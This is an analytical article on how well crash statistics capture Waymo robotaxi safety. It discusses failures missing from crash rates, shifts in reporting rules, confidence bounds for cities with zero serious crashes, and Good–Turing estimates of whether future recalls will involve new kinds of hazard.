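The car's speed before she appeared deserves more attention. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Here the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so that amount was 17² − 6², or 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that started braking at the same place from just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

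Waymo's claim that an attentive human driver would have hit the pedestrian harder does not show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed. If the imagined human was also doing 17 mph, the comparison only measures which of the two brakes sooner. A careful driver might have passed a double-parked car outside a school more slowly, and a robotaxi could do the same.

The crash should be one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's record. Crash rates are well suited to hazards like this one because children run into the road often enough for both human drivers and robotaxis to have a measurable rate. A company also can't improve its rate by ignoring these hazards.

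### Failures that never enter the crash rate

In 2026, 24 Waymos entered closed freeway lanes without hitting anything, so the incidents did not add to the company's crash rate. The robotaxi that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout did not add to it either, even if the delay harmed the patient.

The Arizona news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that NHTSA's data up to May 2026 contained no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Waymo's recall filing lists six cars that drove into freeway work zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Both statements can be true because NHTSA's data cover crashes.

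Some collisions that robotaxis help cause are missing too. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. After more than two minutes, an SUV swerved to pass it and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

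Understanding AI's account mentions no contact with the Waymo. If there was none, the crash falls outside Waymo's comparison, which includes only crashes in which something touched its car. Waymo has a sound reason for this rule, since police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. But the rule suits human drivers better than robotaxis, because people seldom stop in a freeway lane when they are unsure what to do.

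Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study covers freeways, where human drivers had 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, so the crash's location would have excluded it anyway. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' related criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A low injury rate on city streets is weak evidence about how a car will handle a row of cones at 65 mph.

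Serious crashes are also too rare to give much warning of a bad software update. At Waymo's recorded rate and four million miles a week, the fleet would have about two serious crashes a year. An update that doubled the risk would raise that to between four and five, but that many could easily happen by chance in a single year even if the risk hadn't changed. By contrast, Waymo's monitoring detected its school bus fault within weeks of the software's wide release, because a car did something plainly wrong.

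Even so, the average should count for more than unusual incidents in an estimate of total harm. Waymo's figures imply that its cars avoid one serious crash every five million miles, or about 42 a year at the current pace. Even if one in 50 entries into a closed lane ended with a car hitting a worker, 24 entries would injure an average of about 0.5 workers. The benchmark would have to be very wrong for the harm from these incidents to outweigh the crashes avoided.

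That calculation does not justify leaving the closed-lane problem in place, since Waymo can fix it and keep the benefit. It also adds together harm to different people. A road crew gains little from fewer crashes at city intersections if robotaxis drive into its work zone.

### Which incidents become known

People share videos of robotaxis doing something strange but rarely of one waiting correctly behind a school bus, so viral clips exaggerate how often the cars behave oddly.

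Other failures go unnoticed. Austin found its school bus violations only by searching camera footage after the Atlanta incident. A city without cameras on its buses might have had just as many violations without recording any.

Official crash counts depend on reporting rules and on how far the cars drive. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Its yearly mileage in Los Angeles grew from about 5 million to 33 million over the same period, so the rate fell from roughly 14 crashes per million miles to 7 even though the count tripled.

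A rule change may explain part of that fall. NHTSA originally required reports of any physical contact, however slight. In June 2025 it set a minimum level of property damage, so Waymo no longer had to report some scrapes it would have reported in 2024. Injury crashes are a better guide to the trend because companies had to report them under both versions of the rule.

The data also cover Waymo far more than its competitors. Waymo was involved in 488 of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study. Jang found that researchers can accidentally make Waymo's share even larger when they filter reports by driver type. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting only the reports marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 leaves 455 Waymo crashes and one that didn't involve Waymo.

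Waymo was the only company in the IIHS study to publish enough mileage for a comparison. Tesla and Zoox appear in fewer well-known incidents, but they drive far less, and without enough mileage data nobody can say whether they are safer than Waymo.

California widened its reporting rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists four categories for the new reports: miles driven, braking events, system failures and immobilised vehicles. The immobilised vehicles category should capture stalls like those in the San Francisco blackout, but a car that drives smoothly through a closed work zone does not clearly belong in any of the four.

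### What zero crashes can prove

Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists each city as a 100 per cent reduction. By the *rule of three*, the true rate of such crashes could still be as high as about 3/*n* per million miles, at 95 per cent confidence, after *n* million miles without one.

The rule follows because the chance of having no serious crashes in *n* million miles is about e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the rate of serious crashes per million miles. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3.

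| City | Million miles without a serious crash | Highest plausible rate (per million miles) | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles supports a reduction in serious crashes of at least 70 per cent compared with human drivers, while its record in Austin only just supports any reduction. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars have had no serious crashes so far, but they could still be more dangerous than human drivers. Human drivers would average about two serious crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

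Deaths are rarer still. In the IIHS data, human drivers have about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, which would mean about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes involving Waymos in that period, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. If Waymo's true rate matched the human rate, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance. The result is encouraging, but Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

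### Ten common hazards or a thousand rare ones

An average also doesn't show how many different problems a company still has to fix. Suppose two fleets each meet a situation they can't handle once every 100,000 miles. Ten kinds of hazard cause all the trouble in the first fleet, while a thousand kinds, each a hundred times rarer, cause it in the second.

| | Ten common hazards | A thousand rare hazards |
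|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once every | 1 million miles | 100 million miles |
| Surprises of any kind | One every 100,000 miles | One every 100,000 miles |
| Fixing one kind removes | 10% of surprises | 0.1% of surprises |
| Kinds not yet met after 10 million miles | Almost certainly none | About 905 |
| Kinds not yet met after 271 million miles | None | About 66 |

Fixing hazards one at a time works for the first company. It will meet nearly all of them in its first few million miles, and five fixes will halve its surprises. The second company needs 500 fixes to do the same. Even if it fixed every hazard perfectly after one encounter, it would still meet a new kind about every 1.5 million miles once it had driven 271 million miles. For a fleet of Waymo's size, that would be two or three times a week.

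Philip Koopman has long argued that self-driving cars may face a *heavy tail* of surprises, meaning many different hazards that are each rare but together add up to a substantial risk. If he is right, each recall fixes a real fault but barely changes the overall risk from surprises. A general rule, such as Google's rule of slowing down when in doubt, would help more because it applies to many kinds of hazard.

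### Whether the next surprise will be new

A company can estimate from its own records which of the two problems it has. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events.

This works because an event removed at random from the record can be treated as the next to happen. It would be new exactly when its kind had occurred only once, since no other event of that kind would remain.

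After 10 million miles, each fleet would have recorded about 100 surprises. The first would have met each of its ten hazards about ten times and none just once, so the estimate is close to zero. The second would have met about 90 kinds of surprise only once, so the estimate is 90 per cent. The estimates differ even though both fleets meet surprises at the same rate.

Eight of Waymo's recalls between February 2024 and November 2026 allow a rough estimate of the chance that the next recall will concern something new. Two concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other six each had a different subject: towed vehicles, school buses, floods, hand signals, poles, and chains and gates. Since six of the eight were one of a kind, the estimate is 75 per cent. If poles, chains and gates are counted as one kind of obstacle, only four recalls are one of a kind, and the estimate falls to 50 per cent.

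Counting incidents instead would put the chance that the next one is of a new kind at only about 5 per cent. The filings behind these recalls list at least 57 incidents, and only three kinds appear once: the pole, the flood in San Antonio and the officer directing traffic.

One fault can cause a dozen or more incidents before Waymo fixes it, which suggests that Waymo could prevent many incidents by reacting faster to the first of each kind. The next recall is then likely to concern a different fault, which suggests a long tail of problems.

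The numbers are very small, and the method depends on the mix of hazards staying the same. Waymo changes that mix whenever it fixes a fault or moves into a new city. It could make a much better estimate from its internal records, which also include the near misses that never reach a regulator.

### What counts as an edge case

Companies tend to describe such incidents as exceptions. Cruise's chief executive called the 2023 dragging an "edge case", and Waymo described the towed pickup and the closed-lane incidents in similar terms. In its July 2026 letter, quoted by Stumpf, NHTSA rejected the label for emergency scenes.

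Some of the disagreement comes from using "unusual" both for what one driver rarely meets and for what a whole fleet rarely meets. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, or just under 900,000 miles each. Its fleet drives four million miles a week, or more than four lifetimes. A situation that an average driver meets once in a lifetime is therefore a weekly event for the fleet, which is what NHTSA regulates.

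The term also doesn't distinguish rare situations from rare failures. School buses with their signals on are common, and Waymo's cars usually stopped for them correctly but occasionally did not. The badly towed pickup was a rare situation, but two Waymos hit it.

Developers need different methods to find rare failures in common situations and failures in unusual situations. They can find the first kind by testing a common situation thousands of times in varied lighting, weather and traffic. More tests of familiar scenes would not have uncovered the pickup problem, because someone first had to think of testing a vehicle that faces one way and travels another.
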